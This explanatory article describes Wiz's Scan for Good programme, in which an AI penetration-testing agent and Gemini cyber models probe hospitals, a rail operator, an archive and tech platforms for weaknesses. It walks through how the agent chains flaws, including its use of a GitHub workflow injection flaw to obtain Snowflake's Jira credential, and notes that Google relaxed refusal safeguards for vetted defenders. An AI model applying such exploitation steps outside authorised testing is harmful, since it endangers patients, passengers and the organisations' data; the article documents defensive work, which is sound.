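# Scan for Good: Wiz's free AI security scanning for critical infrastructure

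## What did Wiz announce, and who can apply?

On 24 September 2026 Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, launched Scan for Good, a programme in which AI systems and human researchers look for security weaknesses in the websites and online services of hospitals, transport operators, public bodies and nonprofits, and help fix them. Ami Luttwak, one of Wiz's founders, and Gal Nagli announced it on the company's blog. *Scan for Good* (Luttwak and Nagli, 2026) argues that someone on the defenders' side should look for weaknesses first, because attackers are getting better AI tools and many organisations that communities depend on cannot afford matching defences.

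The scanning is free. Geller (2026) reported in *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities in railroads, hospitals*, an article for the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, that Wiz had invited all infrastructure operators to apply. Wiz began the work before the launch. Luttwak and Nagli say it has already led to hundreds of fixes, and their examples include a rail operator and two hospitals.

### Wiz and its owner

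Wiz sells software that connects to a customer's code and cloud accounts (computing power and storage rented from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle) and identifies the security problems that most need attention. Luttwak and three other Israeli entrepreneurs founded the New York company in 2020, according to J-Wire's *Wiz joins Google* (2026). CTech's *The day after the deal* noted that Luttwak was its chief technology officer when Google completed the purchase.

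Google (2025) announced on 18 March 2025 that it had agreed to buy Wiz for $32 billion in cash. The deal, Google's largest acquisition, passed US antitrust review that November, and the European Commission approved it without conditions in February 2026. Google (2026) announced the completion on 11 March 2026. The companies gave no new financial terms that day, so the $32 billion in SecurityWeek's *Wiz Joins Google Cloud as Landmark Acquisition Closes* (2026) is the price from the original agreement. Wiz became part of Google Cloud but kept its own brand, and it still serves customers who use rival clouds.

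The company's Wiz Research team looks for flaws in widely used software and also checks what the AI finds in Scan for Good. The team became much better known a month after the launch. KJZZ's *Hacking attempts rise after flaws found in program affecting 70% of websites* (2026) reports that Wiz Research used OpenAI's technology to find severe flaws in PHP, a programming language that helps run some 70% of the world's websites, and that governments from Britain to Japan hurried to protect their sites.

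### The parts played by Google DeepMind and CISA

Luttwak and Nagli thank the AI laboratory Google DeepMind for "partnering with us to ensure the success of Scan for Good". Google owns both Wiz and DeepMind, and the two had already worked together. In a review of its first six months under Google, Wiz described working closely with the DeepMind researchers behind Gemini Cyber, a security version of Google's Gemini model, and launching AI Threat Defense, a product that draws on Wiz, DeepMind and Google's security firm Mandiant.

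DeepMind's most visible contribution to Scan for Good is an AI model. Raluca Ada Popa, who heads Gemini security there, wrote in a statement for the launch that models like Gemini Cyber offer a chance to give defenders the advantage over attackers. Antipov (2026), in *Google направит ИИ-хакеров на больницы и транспорт*, a report for the Russian security site SecurityLab, writes that the programme is based on Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and the Red Agent, Wiz's AI system that tests applications as an attacker would. Luttwak and Nagli are less specific, citing the Red Agent and "additional internal AI research capabilities".

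The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government agency that helps protect critical infrastructure from attack, has a looser connection to the project. Luttwak and Nagli thank it for engaging with them "to offer their collaboration and guidance", but they don't say that it runs the scans, pays for them, chooses who gets one or vouches for the results.

The announcement also includes a statement from Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director. Andersen praises "defensive vulnerability discovery" and describes the agency's support for using AI in this work as part of carrying out President Trump's Executive Order 14409. The statement doesn't mention Wiz or Scan for Good, so a hospital manager can take it as a sign of official goodwill towards this kind of testing, but not as government certification of this service.

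### The basic terms, explained with a clinic

Security people use a handful of words in fairly fixed senses, and a small medical clinic can illustrate nearly all of them.

Say the lock on the clinic's side door is so worn that the door opens when someone lifts the handle. The lock is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Say a receptionist also keeps the spare key to the records room under a flowerpot beside the pavement. The key is an *exposure*. Online, an exposure is a system, file or credential (a password or digital key) that should not be reachable from the public internet but is. The key itself works properly, but the receptionist left it in the wrong place.

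Neither problem looks terrible alone. The side door opens onto a corridor with nothing worth stealing, and the key is useless to someone who cannot get into the building. Together, they let a stranger walk from the street to the patient files. That route is an *attack path*, a series of weaknesses, each perhaps minor, that together lead to something valuable. Luttwak and Nagli base much of their case on this idea. They argue that critical risk often comes from a combination of settings, permissions, user identities and application behaviour that "may appear benign individually", and that finding such combinations used to take experts a lot of time.

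Wiz describes the Red Agent as an AI-powered "pentester", short for penetration tester. A *penetration test* is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses, much as a clinic might hire a locksmith to try to get in and report back.

*Validation* means checking that a suspected weakness is real and what it would allow. The tester can stop once that is clear, without going through the exposed data. Luttwak and Nagli give the example of a municipal service that left the personal data of about 5,000 elderly residents exposed, where Wiz confirmed the risk without collecting the data in bulk.

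*Remediation* means fixing the weakness and dealing with its consequences. The clinic moves the key indoors, changes the records-room lock in case somebody copied the key, and checks whether any files are missing. Online, this means replacing a leaked credential and searching the system's logs for signs that a stranger used it.

*Critical infrastructure* means systems whose failure would harm people or the economy, such as a region's only emergency hospital, its water supply or its railway. A small clinic is less critical because most patients can go elsewhere if it shuts for a day.

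Luttwak and Nagli, writing for Wiz, use "exposure" broadly. Their examples include an unsafe file upload and missing access controls, which are vulnerabilities in the sense above, so their figure of hundreds of fixed exposures presumably includes both vulnerabilities and exposures in the narrower sense.

### Who is eligible, and how to apply

Luttwak and Nagli offer the service to organisations where a successful attack "could have an outsized impact", and list critical infrastructure, public services, healthcare and nonprofits. Their subtitle limits the offer to "under-resourced organizations". *AI scanning tools found security gaps at rail operator and hospitals* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a report for the US government-technology site Nextgov/FCW, also describes an effort for organisations with limited cyber resources. Geller describes the invitation as open to all infrastructure operators and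 mentions no such condition.

The difference does not matter for a small charity or a rural hospital, which qualifies either way. It is less clear whether a large electricity company with its own security department qualifies. Geller's wording includes it, but it may not be the kind of applicant Luttwak and Nagli have in mind, and Wiz does not appear to have published criteria that would settle the question, such as a limit on budget or staff.

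The work done so far does not make clear who can apply either. Alongside the hospitals and public bodies, Luttwak and Nagli describe a separate category, "foundational digital infrastructure", meaning technology platforms that many other organisations rely on. Their examples include a cloud infrastructure provider and an enterprise data platform, which Antipov identifies as Snowflake. Companies of that size can pay for security. They seem to be included because many others would suffer if they failed, so need is evidently only one of the grounds for inclusion. Luttwak and Nagli do not explain whether a platform company applies as a hospital would or whether Wiz approaches it.

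Hospitals and other organisations outside the United States seem to be eligible, even though CISA is involved. Wiz helped the national archive of a country in Europe, the Middle East or Africa, and Popa writes of working to "scale that impact globally" in the coming months.

Organisations apply to Wiz, and the launch post links to a page for the programme on the company's website. According to Antipov's summary of the rules, Wiz may test a system if its owner explicitly consents, runs a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope) or has a vulnerability disclosure policy (published terms for outsiders who test the owner's systems and report flaws). An organisation with such a policy could therefore hear from Wiz about a weakness without having asked for a scan.

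### What Wiz examines, and what an organisation gets

The stated scope is "publicly facing websites, APIs, and applications", and only where Wiz has authorisation. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program request data from another or send it commands. A hospital's booking app, for instance, might use one to fetch the free appointments. Outsiders can reach all three over the internet. Staff laptops, the hospital's internal network and the machines on its wards would presumably fall outside the scope, unless somebody has made them reachable from the internet too.

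Luttwak and Nagli write that much of the attention to AI in security has gone to models that find "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, largely by reading and reasoning over program code. While building the Red Agent, they saw what they considered a more immediate gap in applications that are already running and open to the internet, so they chose to focus there. An organisation can run software with no known flaw and still leave a database open by mistake, and a review of the code alone might not reveal that.

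Wiz's published cases are the best guide to what an accepted organisation receives. After the AI finds a weakness, Wiz Research tests it only far enough to confirm that the danger is real and tells the organisation privately. Wiz then works with the organisation to fix the problem. For the national archive, this meant correcting the permissions on an administrator key that had given full control over millions of files. Wiz gave the enterprise data platform more extensive help, which included replacing leaked credentials and dealing with the knock-on effects. Antipov adds that a person checks every finding, assesses its consequences and decides how to report it.

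Wiz picked these past cases, and they do not guarantee equal help for every applicant. Wiz does not appear to have published how many organisations it can take, how long they will wait, or how it will choose among them if too many apply. It is also unclear whether it will scan an accepted organisation once or repeatedly. This matters because websites change all the time, and a clean result one month offers little assurance about the next. Although the scanning is free, an organisation's own staff or contractors will still have to spend time on repairs, whatever help Wiz gives.

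### Does the scanning reach industrial equipment?

Geller's report begins by describing the work more broadly, as a search for weaknesses in the operational technology of under-resourced utilities and in software that much online activity depends on. Operational technology is the equipment that runs physical processes, such as the controllers that open valves in a waterworks, switch current in a substation or move the points on a railway. This equipment is different from websites, APIs and applications, so a water company could form quite different expectations depending on which account it read.

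Operational technology and publicly facing applications overlap to some extent. Some industrial equipment has a control page that opens in an ordinary web browser, and if an operator has left that page reachable from the internet, it is both. The Red Agent may well be able to deal with such a page. Computer Weekly's *Wiz founder*, a report from the Google Cloud Next conference in April 2026, where Wiz presented the agent as a commercial product, lists operational technology among the assets the agent can identify and run penetration tests on. But that describes what the product can do for a paying customer who points it at its own systems, and it does not show that Scan for Good offers the same.

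The published cases support the narrower reading. None of the public-interest organisations that Luttwak and Nagli describe is a water or power utility, and they do not report testing physical equipment in any of the cases. The closest case is the rail operator, where a leaked database gave access to administrator sessions that controlled routes, schedules and service announcements. An intruder could have disrupted trains through this office system without access to the signals.

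Geller also quotes Luttwak and Nagli's sentence about websites, APIs and applications directly below the broader description. That sentence is safer to rely on because it is the company's own statement of what it will examine. On that basis, a water utility that applies can expect Wiz to look at its website, customer portal and any internet-facing login pages. The utility should ask before assuming that the offer extends to its pumps and valves. If it does, the utility has reason to be cautious, because a test that goes wrong on running equipment can have physical effects.

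## What did the AI find at the rail operator, the hospitals and elsewhere?

Wiz has described five cases at public-interest organisations: a public rail operator, a public hospital, a private hospital, a municipality and a national archive. Luttwak and Nagli give each a sentence or two. They say that the programme's AI systems found all five weaknesses autonomously and that Wiz worked with each organisation on the repairs.

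Luttwak and Nagli name none of the five organisations, and they give a rough location only for the archive. They also don't say when the AI found each weakness, how long it had been open by then, or whether anyone else had got in. They probably left these details out on purpose, since a name and a date could help someone who wanted to try the same organisation again. Whether anyone else got in matters most to the patients and residents whose records were exposed, because fixing a weakness doesn't retrieve records that someone has already copied. Antipov reports that a check of the logs at Snowflake, one of the technology companies Wiz helped, found no sign of an intruder. Luttwak and Nagli mention no such check for any of the five.

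### The rail operator

The rail operator had a leaked production database, meaning the one behind the live service. It contained active administrator sessions. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives their browser a temporary pass so they don't have to enter their password again at every click. Anyone with a copy of the passes in this database could act as an administrator until they expired.

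An intruder could have used them to control routes, schedules, service announcements and the administrator accounts. Control of the accounts is arguably the most serious, because it would have let the intruder decide who could use the system and lock out the operator's own staff.

Luttwak and Nagli write that Wiz helped the operator secure the system "before public transportation could be disrupted". Wiz evidently knows of no disruption, but somebody could still have read the database. Luttwak and Nagli don't say whether the operator closed off the database, cancelled the sessions or did both. Closing off the database alone would not have been enough if anyone had already copied a pass that was still valid.

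The "routes" in Wiz's account seem much more likely to be timetable routes, meaning services such as the line from the airport to the central station. The word appears next to schedules and service announcements, and DiMolfetta likewise describes access to "rail administration systems". Wiz does not say which meaning it intends, however, and the case is easy to misread as a story about somebody taking over trains, because signallers also speak of setting a route when they line up the points and signals so that a train can pass through a junction.

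An administrative system stores and publishes information that people act on, such as timetables, notices, bookings and staff accounts. A physical control system is operational technology, and on a railway it is supposed to block any command that would send two trains into each other's path.

If an intruder edited the timetable so that two trains were due at the same platform at the same time, passengers would crowd the platform and the service might be badly disrupted. The signals should still hold the second train outside the station. An intruder who controlled the signals could remove that protection, and people could die.

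Judging by the published details, the rail case belongs on the administrative side. Wiz reports neither gaining control of signals, points, brakes or power supply nor ruling it out. Given Wiz Research's rule of minimal testing, the researchers presumably stopped at the administrator sessions without checking what else the system connected to. Whether an intruder could have got from the timetable to the signals depends on how the operator had linked its networks, which Wiz has not described. It is reasonable to infer from the case that an intruder could have badly disrupted the service, but not that they could have caused a collision.

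Luttwak and Nagli describe only one rail operator, although Geller's headline refers to "railroads". They don't say whether the operator runs a national network, a metro or a few trams.

### The two hospitals

At the public hospital, missing access controls exposed staff contact information and let anyone online control a mobile alert channel that reached the whole hospital. Wiz doesn't say what the hospital sends over the channel. Hospitals commonly use such channels to call staff to an emergency, warn of a computer failure or order an evacuation. If this one did, an intruder could have sent everyone a false alarm and pulled staff away from patients. After repeated false alarms, some staff might have ignored a real one.

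The contact details are a smaller problem, but a fraudster could use a list of hospital staff and their phone numbers to call a ward and pose as the IT department.

An unsafe upload on the private hospital's public appointment-booking site gave control of a hospital server. The weakness also exposed patient identifiers, clinical information and patients' signatures consenting to treatment. Patients can't change a diagnosis after a leak, as they could a password, and they can't easily change a signature.

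An intruder who controls a server can generally do more than read what is on it. They may be able to alter or delete records or shut the machine down, and Antipov remarks that at critical infrastructure an error of this sort can quickly become more serious than an ordinary data leak. Luttwak and Nagli don't say how many patients the records covered or what else the server did, so it is unclear how bad the harm would have been here. Losing the server might have closed the booking page for a day or stopped something the wards relied on.

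They say that Wiz worked with every organisation on remediation, but not what either hospital changed.

Wiz reports no access to medical devices in either case. Infusion pumps, ventilators and patient monitors are a hospital's physical control systems, in the sense that they act on a patient's body. The booking server and the alert channel are administrative, but a message sent through the alert channel at the wrong moment could still hurt a patient. Wiz Research usually stops early, so, as with the railway, the lack of reported access is weak evidence about whether an intruder could have reached a device.

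### The municipality and the national archive

The municipality ran a data service on the public internet that exposed personal, health and financial information about roughly 5,000 elderly residents. Wiz doesn't report that an attacker could change or control anything there, and in that respect this is the mildest of the five cases. The combination of data still makes the exposure serious, because a caller who knows a resident's name, illness and finances can convincingly pose as their bank or clinic.

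The number of residents may be approximate because Wiz did not download the records in bulk. Luttwak and Nagli don't explain what was wrong with the service, why it held financial and health data together, or what the municipality did to fix the problem.

An administrator key to what Luttwak and Nagli call a nationally significant archive was exposed on a public web server. Anyone who found it could read, write and delete 8.8 million files. Reading may be the least serious risk, since archives exist partly so that people can read them, though some hold closed files and Wiz does not say whether this one does. Deletion would have been worse, especially if the archive keeps no separate copies. Quiet alteration might have been the hardest to put right, because staff notice a missing file sooner than a changed date in a file that is still there.

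Correcting the key's permissions is the only repair that Luttwak and Nagli specify in the five cases. They don't mention replacing the key, although a copied key is of little use once its permissions are limited.

The archive's key could have been exposed for a long time. ITPro's *Researchers warn thousands of active AWS access keys are publicly exposed* covers Truffle Security's study of leaked keys for Amazon's cloud service. The firm's scanners verified 64,024 unique pairs of keys among 431,875 public findings dating back to August 2022. Tens of thousands of the keys still work, and hundreds carry full administrator rights. Wiz doesn't say which company's service the archive's key was for, so we can't draw conclusions about this key from the study. But the findings make it unsafe to assume that an owner will notice and cancel a leaked administrator key.

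### The technology companies

Wiz also found weaknesses at companies whose services many other organisations build on. One runs a leading platform for AI training data. Missing access controls there, combined with an injection flaw (one that makes a database treat a visitor's input as a command), meant an outsider could have reached customers' proprietary data and projects and leaked or altered them. Alteration is the more insidious danger, because a customer might train a model on the altered data and never learn why it behaved oddly.

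At a website-building and commerce platform, the flaw was in a payments service that multiple shops shared. It exposed customers' names, card brands, expiry dates and partial card numbers, and Wiz confirmed that it affected the whole platform. A thief could not normally pay with a partial card number, but could quote it to a customer over the phone to seem genuine. Presumably the shopkeepers were not at fault and could not have prevented or fixed the flaw.

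A cloud infrastructure provider had left a credential in the public code of its website, and an attacker could have used it to publish malicious software. In August, about five weeks before Scan for Good launched, Poireault (2026) reported in *Wiz AI Agent Finds Critical Snowflake GitHub Repo Flaw* that credentials were also at risk at Snowflake.

### A flaw in software that many hospitals share

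A week after the launch, Google announced another healthcare finding. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Wiz was using Argon, Google's new AI model, in Scan for Good, and that the model found a critical vulnerability in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and Google says earlier leading models had missed it.

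The flaw in the shared product could turn out to be the programme's most far-reaching discovery, because it can affect every hospital that runs the software. The private hospital's booking site, as far as anyone has said, put only that hospital's patients at risk. Google has not said how many hospitals use the shared product. The risk may also vary between them, since a hospital that keeps the software on its internal network may be in much less danger than one that has opened it to the internet.

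Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had patched it, according to Help Net Security. *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software* (Bruce, 2026), an article in the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review, also notes that the vendor is unnamed. Withholding these details is sensible while a flaw remains open, but a hospital manager who read the news in October could not tell from it whether to worry. The count of two hospitals stays the same because Google described a flaw in a product, not a test at a third hospital.

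### The kinds of weakness

Most of the findings fit into four kinds.

- **Missing access control:** the system hands over data or obeys commands without checking whether the person asking has permission.
- **Exposed credential:** a password or digital key is somewhere strangers can read it.
- **Unsafe upload:** a website accepts files from visitors without checking them properly, and a harmful file can end up giving its sender control of the server.
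- **Leaked database:** outsiders can get at the store of data behind a service directly, without going through the website that is supposed to guard it.

| Kind of weakness | Organisation | What an outsider could see | What an outsider could change or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing access control | Public hospital | Staff contact information | Hospital-wide alert channel |
| Missing access control, with an injection flaw | AI training-data platform | Customers' training data and projects | The same data and projects |
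| Probably missing access control | Municipality | Personal, health and financial data of about 5,000 residents | Nothing reported |
| Exposed credential | National archive | 8.8 million files | The same files, including deletion |
| Exposed credential | Cloud infrastructure provider | The credential itself | Publication of malicious software |
| Unsafe upload | Private hospital | Patient identifiers, clinical information, consent signatures | A hospital server |
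| Leaked database | Public rail operator | Active administrator sessions | Routes, schedules, announcements, administrator accounts |
| Not stated | Website and commerce platform | Names and partial card details | Nothing reported |
| Not stated | Shared hospital software | Sensitive personal information | Nothing reported |

Some of these placements are judgement calls. Luttwak and Nagli don't say what was wrong at the municipality, and a leaked database would fit nearly as well. They call the commerce platform's flaw a zero-day, which doesn't tell us what kind of flaw it was. The rail case belongs under two headings because an attacker would have got in through the database and done the damage with the administrator sessions stored there, which work much like credentials.

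In four of the five public-interest cases, an outsider could have changed or controlled something as well as read it. The dangers in those cases were a false alarm, a hijacked server, a scrambled timetable and a damaged archive, all more pressing than the loss of privacy. Privacy seems to have been the main concern only for the municipality.

Wiz chose these examples, so they don't indicate how common each kind of problem is. Tests by Armadin, a startup launched by Mandiant founder Kevin Mandia, offer a rough comparison. Armadin tests companies' defences with AI-driven attacks on their live systems, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Armadin Tests Find 88% of Severe Flaws Outside Vendor Advisories* covers its November report. Of the critical and high-severity weaknesses Armadin found, attackers could reach nearly 70% without logging in. Just under half of the attack paths that began without a login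 relied on an exposed credential. Nearly 90% of those credentials were easy to reach, often in code repositories, configuration files, backups or logs.

The 88% in the title is the share of severe weaknesses that an organisation would not have learned about from suppliers' security notices or other outside sources. Most of these were defects in software the clients had written themselves. Another large group came from purchased products set up in ways no notice covers, such as an administrator's console left open to the internet. Only 9% of the critical ones were zero-days that Armadin discovered. This fits Luttwak and Nagli's decision to focus on running applications.

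Armadin has an interest in that conclusion too, since it sells the testing. It did not disclose how many organisations or findings its figures cover, and the companies that hire such a firm may differ a lot from a small hospital or a town council. The figures make it plausible that the weaknesses Wiz found are ordinary, but they don't show how often such weaknesses occur in public services.

Armadin also found that organisations could fix 93% of the severe findings without waiting for anyone else. An archive can also correct the permissions on its own key, but a hospital that runs the flawed healthcare software probably has to wait for the vendor to fix it.

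## How does the AI look for weaknesses?

Scan for Good relies mainly on the Red Agent, which Wiz also sells to companies. Wiz announced the agent at the RSA security conference in 2026, opened a public preview on 22 April and made it generally available before Scan for Good began. Wiz does not appear to have published a separate technical description of Scan for Good, so the best guide to the method is what it tells prospective customers about the Red Agent.

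### The steps of a scan

In its launch post, Wiz (2026) says the agent has a crawler that finds things to test and an attack engine that tests them.

The crawler begins with the program code that a website sends to any visitor's browser. That code often contains the addresses of the APIs behind the page. The crawler collects these addresses, including those of services that no page links to any more, such as a trial version that the developers forgot to switch off.

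The engine then works out how each service should behave. Many APIs have a specification, a document listing the requests the service accepts and the replies it gives. For instance, the agent could learn from the specification of a hospital's booking service that patients look up their appointments by number. A possible weakness is that the service may not check that the appointment belongs to the person asking. The agent sends a request to find out, and chooses its next request based on the reply. Even a refusal can help, since it may reveal what kind of pass the service expects.

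The agent also tries to combine what it has learned. Wiz gives the example of an online community that only logged-in members should have been able to read. The service behind it denied the agent access at first, but the agent then found that an identifier on the public login page was enough to get in. It reached thousands of members' records and their private discussions, which Wiz says took five minutes. The identifier is not alarming by itself, and a person reviewing the page could easily have missed it.

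When the agent finds a password or digital key on a public website or in public code, another component checks whether it still works and what it gives access to, according to Wiz's announcement of the product's general release. The national archive's key, for instance, would have mattered little if somebody had already cancelled it.

The scanning takes a lot of computing. Wiz says that on the busiest day of the preview, the agent scanned 350,000 assets, such as websites and APIs, and processed 480 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. That is about 1.4 million tokens per asset, roughly the length of ten novels.

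### Conventional scanners

A conventional scanner compares what it finds on a system with a list of known flaws and the patterns that reveal them. In the clinic, it would be like an inspector with a list of recalled lock models. The inspector can check every door in minutes, but will miss a receptionist who hands the records-room key to anyone who asks, because that problem isn't on any list.

Wiz found that an airline's system issued each visitor a pass but did not later check what that visitor was allowed to see. Security people call this kind of mistake a logic flaw. Because of it, the AI agent could read two years of passengers' personal data and change live bookings. The airline had built the system for itself, so no public catalogue of flaws would have listed this one.

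Wiz's claim that such flaws are "impossible to find with traditional scanning approaches" is marketing and may be overstated. The company's older scanning product already checks for common configuration mistakes as well as catalogued flaws, and leaving a database open to the internet is a fairly common mistake. A conventional scanner might therefore have caught one or two of the problems in the launch post, perhaps including the rail operator's database. The others, such as the hospital alert channel that accepted commands from anyone, make a stronger case for the agent, because a tool has to identify what the service is for before it can detect that something is wrong.

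### AI that reads source code

Another kind of AI looks for unknown flaws by reading a program's source code, the text its programmers wrote. Google's *A summer of security* describes one such agent, Big Sleep, built by DeepMind and Google's Project Zero team. Big Sleep had found its first real-world vulnerability by November 2024. It later found a serious flaw, previously known only to attackers, in SQLite, a widely used database program.

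According to Google Cloud, Google's current tool for this work, CodeMender, scans code for flaws, confirms them by attacking the program, and writes fixes. In November, Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (2026) reported that customers could now run CodeMender's trial attacks inside an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer). The tool was still in preview.

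A tool that reads source code, such as CodeMender, can find a flaw before anyone uses the software, and one repair can protect every organisation that later installs it. But a hospital often doesn't have the code for the products it buys, and the code alone won't show that the hospital's contractor switched off the login check. The Red Agent usually does black-box testing, which means probing a running system from outside without its source code, so it tests the system as the contractor left it. The disadvantage is that it works on the live service, which patients may be using at the time, while CodeMender can attack a copy.

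Google treats scanning exposed systems and analysing source code as complementary. heise online's *Google Cloud* reports that in the company's combined security service, Wiz examines exposed servers, APIs and credentials while Gemini analyses source code. Google Cloud's *Vulnerability management with AI*, a guide for customers, recommends checking internet-facing systems before using AI scanners on the whole codebase, partly to avoid overwhelming staff with findings. That order makes sense for an organisation with one part-time IT person.

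### Why settings that look harmless can add up

Wiz built its business on finding what it calls "toxic combinations", as ITPro's *'The goal for this year will be to automate all security processes'* (2026) explains. These are mixtures of faulty settings, excessive permissions and overlooked vulnerabilities. Luttwak and Nagli apply the same idea to public services.

Suppose an organisation has 100 settings, accounts and permissions, each of which looks acceptable. They form 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. Nearly all these combinations are harmless, and nobody has time to check them all. Responsibility is often divided as well. One person decides what the website shows and another decides what an account may do, and each can make a defensible choice without knowing about the other's. An experienced tester guesses which few combinations are worth trying. Wiz claims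 that AI can now make such guesses cheaply enough to do this everywhere.

The published cases support the argument to different degrees. The archive's key fits it well, because the key was dangerous through being both public and able to grant administrator rights. The rail operator's database was a more serious risk because it contained sessions that were still active. At the public hospital, however, a single unnoticed mistake, a missing check, seems to have been enough to expose the alert channel.

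It is also unclear how well the agent can spot combinations for organisations in the free programme. For a paying customer, it can see inside the customer's cloud accounts, including their settings and which systems face the internet. Wiz co-founder Yinon Costica told ITPro that the agent uses this "deep visibility" to identify exposures. The agent would not have this view of a hospital that has never used Wiz unless the hospital connected its accounts, and Wiz does not appear to have said whether it asks participants to do that. Without it, the agent has to infer permissions from how the system responds, much as an outside attacker would. It would probably miss some combinations that it would find for a customer.

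### The Snowflake case

The fullest public account of the agent at work concerns Snowflake, the enterprise data platform, which stores and analyses data for other businesses.

Snowflake publishes some of its code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. GitHub lets the owner of a project set up workflows, small automatic jobs that run when something happens. One of Snowflake's workflows ran whenever a member of the public filed a report about the software. It held a credential for Jira, the system in which Snowflake's staff track their tasks. The flaw was that the workflow did not keep a stranger's text separate from its own commands, so a stranger could make it do other things. Wiz (2026) and the press reports together give these dates:

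- 25 August 2025: A Snowflake engineer wrote the unsafe change. GitHub had published a warning against this kind of mistake the month before.
- 18 June 2026: Snowflake added the change to the live project. GitHub's automatic security check examined it and raised no alarm.
- 23 June: The Red Agent, scanning under Snowflake's disclosure programme on the bug-bounty site HackerOne, noticed the flaw and used it to obtain the Jira credential. Wiz reported this to Snowflake, which repaired the workflow the same day.
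- 24 June: Snowflake replaced the credential.
- 17 August: Wiz published its account, then corrected part of it that evening.

The agent's first attempt on 23 June failed with an error. According to Wiz, the agent used the error message to identify the problem, changed its approach and succeeded. A conventional scanner would normally record a failed test and move on, so this is probably the clearest published example of how the two differ.

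The credential let its holder read, but not change, material from Snowflake's engineering, security compliance and bug bounty projects. The bug bounty material may have been the most useful to an attacker, because it could include reports of flaws that Snowflake had not yet fixed. Luttwak and Nagli add that credentials for a marketing database, and therefore customer records, were also at risk. The August account, which they call only the first part of the case study, doesn't cover that database.

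The case also fits the argument about combinations. Anyone could trigger the workflow, a condition that appeared to restrict it had no effect, and the workflow's credential gave access to far more than one public project would seem to need.

Snowflake said that it had investigated and fixed the problem immediately after Wiz's report and that "our investigation found no evidence of unauthorized access". Wiz writes that the logs showed only Wiz had used the flaw during the five days, and that it deleted the data it had accessed. Outsiders can't check either statement because the logs, the Jira permissions and the record of the workflow run are all private, as The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* points out. The existence of the flaw is still about as well established as anything in the programme's record, since Snowflake had little reason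 to confirm an embarrassing flaw unless it was real, and the faulty code and its repair were in a public project.

Wiz's explanation of how the flaw arose was much weaker. The company first wrote that GitHub's AI coding assistant, Copilot, had created it. Reporters at The Hacker News traced the unsafe lines to the engineer through the project's history and found that Copilot had changed a different file. Wiz withdrew the claim within about eight hours. In ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw*, Luttwak accepted that Copilot had not created the lines, but maintained that GitHub's AI scanner had checked them and missed the problem. GitHub says that feature, Copilot Autofix, neither reviewed nor contributed to the code that caused the flaw.

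The mistake doesn't undermine the discovery, but it is a reason for some caution about the hospitals and the railway. Wiz got a detail wrong, and outsiders corrected it in a day because they could look at the code. They can't check Wiz's claims about a hospital it hasn't named.

### What the AI does and what people do

Luttwak and Nagli write that the AI made its discoveries autonomously, by which they seem to mean the search itself. People still decided which organisations the agent could test, and Wiz says its researchers built their own expertise into how it examines a target. The agent therefore relies on human skill more than "autonomously" might suggest, although nobody has to guide it through each scan.

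It is harder to tell whether the agent or the researchers do the validation. In August, Wiz wrote that the agent had found the Snowflake flaw, confirmed what the credential could reach and assessed the possible damage, "all without human intervention". A month later, Luttwak and Nagli credited the researchers with validating every example, including Snowflake. Both could be true if the agent gathers the proof and a person then checks it, which is also how Antipov describes the programme. But the August account is slightly unclear about who did what, since Wiz says "we" wrote the test input and then credits the agent with correcting it.

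The human check matters more to a hospital than who gets credit for the discovery, because an IT manager who receives an unexpected warning from a stranger needs to know that someone has looked at it and can answer questions. Researchers' time is also likely to limit the programme more than computing costs do. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* lists an introductory price for the ordinary 3.8 Flash of $0.75 per million tokens read and $3.75 per million written. At those rates, the 1.4 million tokens for an average asset would cost about $1 to $5.

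### Which AI models are involved

The Red Agent is built around a language model, which Wiz can change. In the spring of 2026, Wiz's *Red Agent and Claude Opus* said the commercial version ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus models "among other models". Google takes a similar approach in its wider security service. It told heise online that some models are better at analysing how an application works and others at cloud settings, and that using cheaper models for routine monitoring saves money.

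Popa's "Gemini Cyber" probably refers to the family of models that DeepMind elsewhere calls "Gemini for cyber", which includes the Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber that Antipov names. Google DeepMind (2026) introduced the family's first model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, on 21 July 2026. It was a small model with extra training in finding, confirming and repairing vulnerabilities. Version 3.8 replaced it in September. Google says the new version shares its foundation with the ordinary 3.8 Flash, and that the developers prioritised repairing flaws over exploiting them. In Wiz's own tests, 3.8 Flash Cyber did better than other leading models and cost less.

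Antipov may well be right about the model in use at the launch, but that model can't explain all the earlier results. The agent found the Snowflake flaw on 23 June, four weeks before Google announced the first of these models. Wiz might have had early access, since Google Cloud's Francis deSouza told ITPro that the company's security teams know in advance what new models will be able to do. The agent is at least as likely to have been using Claude or another model. Luttwak and Nagli do not say which model was used in each case, so the hospital and railway findings are not good evidence for or against any particular model.

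The line-up has changed again since the launch. Google added Gemini 4 Argon and, at the end of October, announced Gemini 4 Carbon.

### Why Google restricts the cyber models

Finding a weakness to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. AI companies therefore train their public models to refuse many requests that look like attacks, which also hinders people who have permission to test a system. Google loosened those safeguards in 3.8 Flash Cyber, so it offers the model only to defenders it has vetted.

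They get it through the Fairwind Program, which Google launched on 2 September 2026 with more than 650 partners. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) says early access gives defenders a "vital adaptation window" to strengthen their systems before attackers can use similar abilities. Governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms get access first. Google has done the same with its newer models. Fairwind members got Argon before the public did, including a version without the cyber safeguards, and *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that they are also getting Carbon first.

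According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. A member may use the models for defence and research, including authorised simulated attacks, but may not share or resell access. Only the member's internal security, incident-response or penetration-testing staff may use the models, and the member must keep track of what those staff do.

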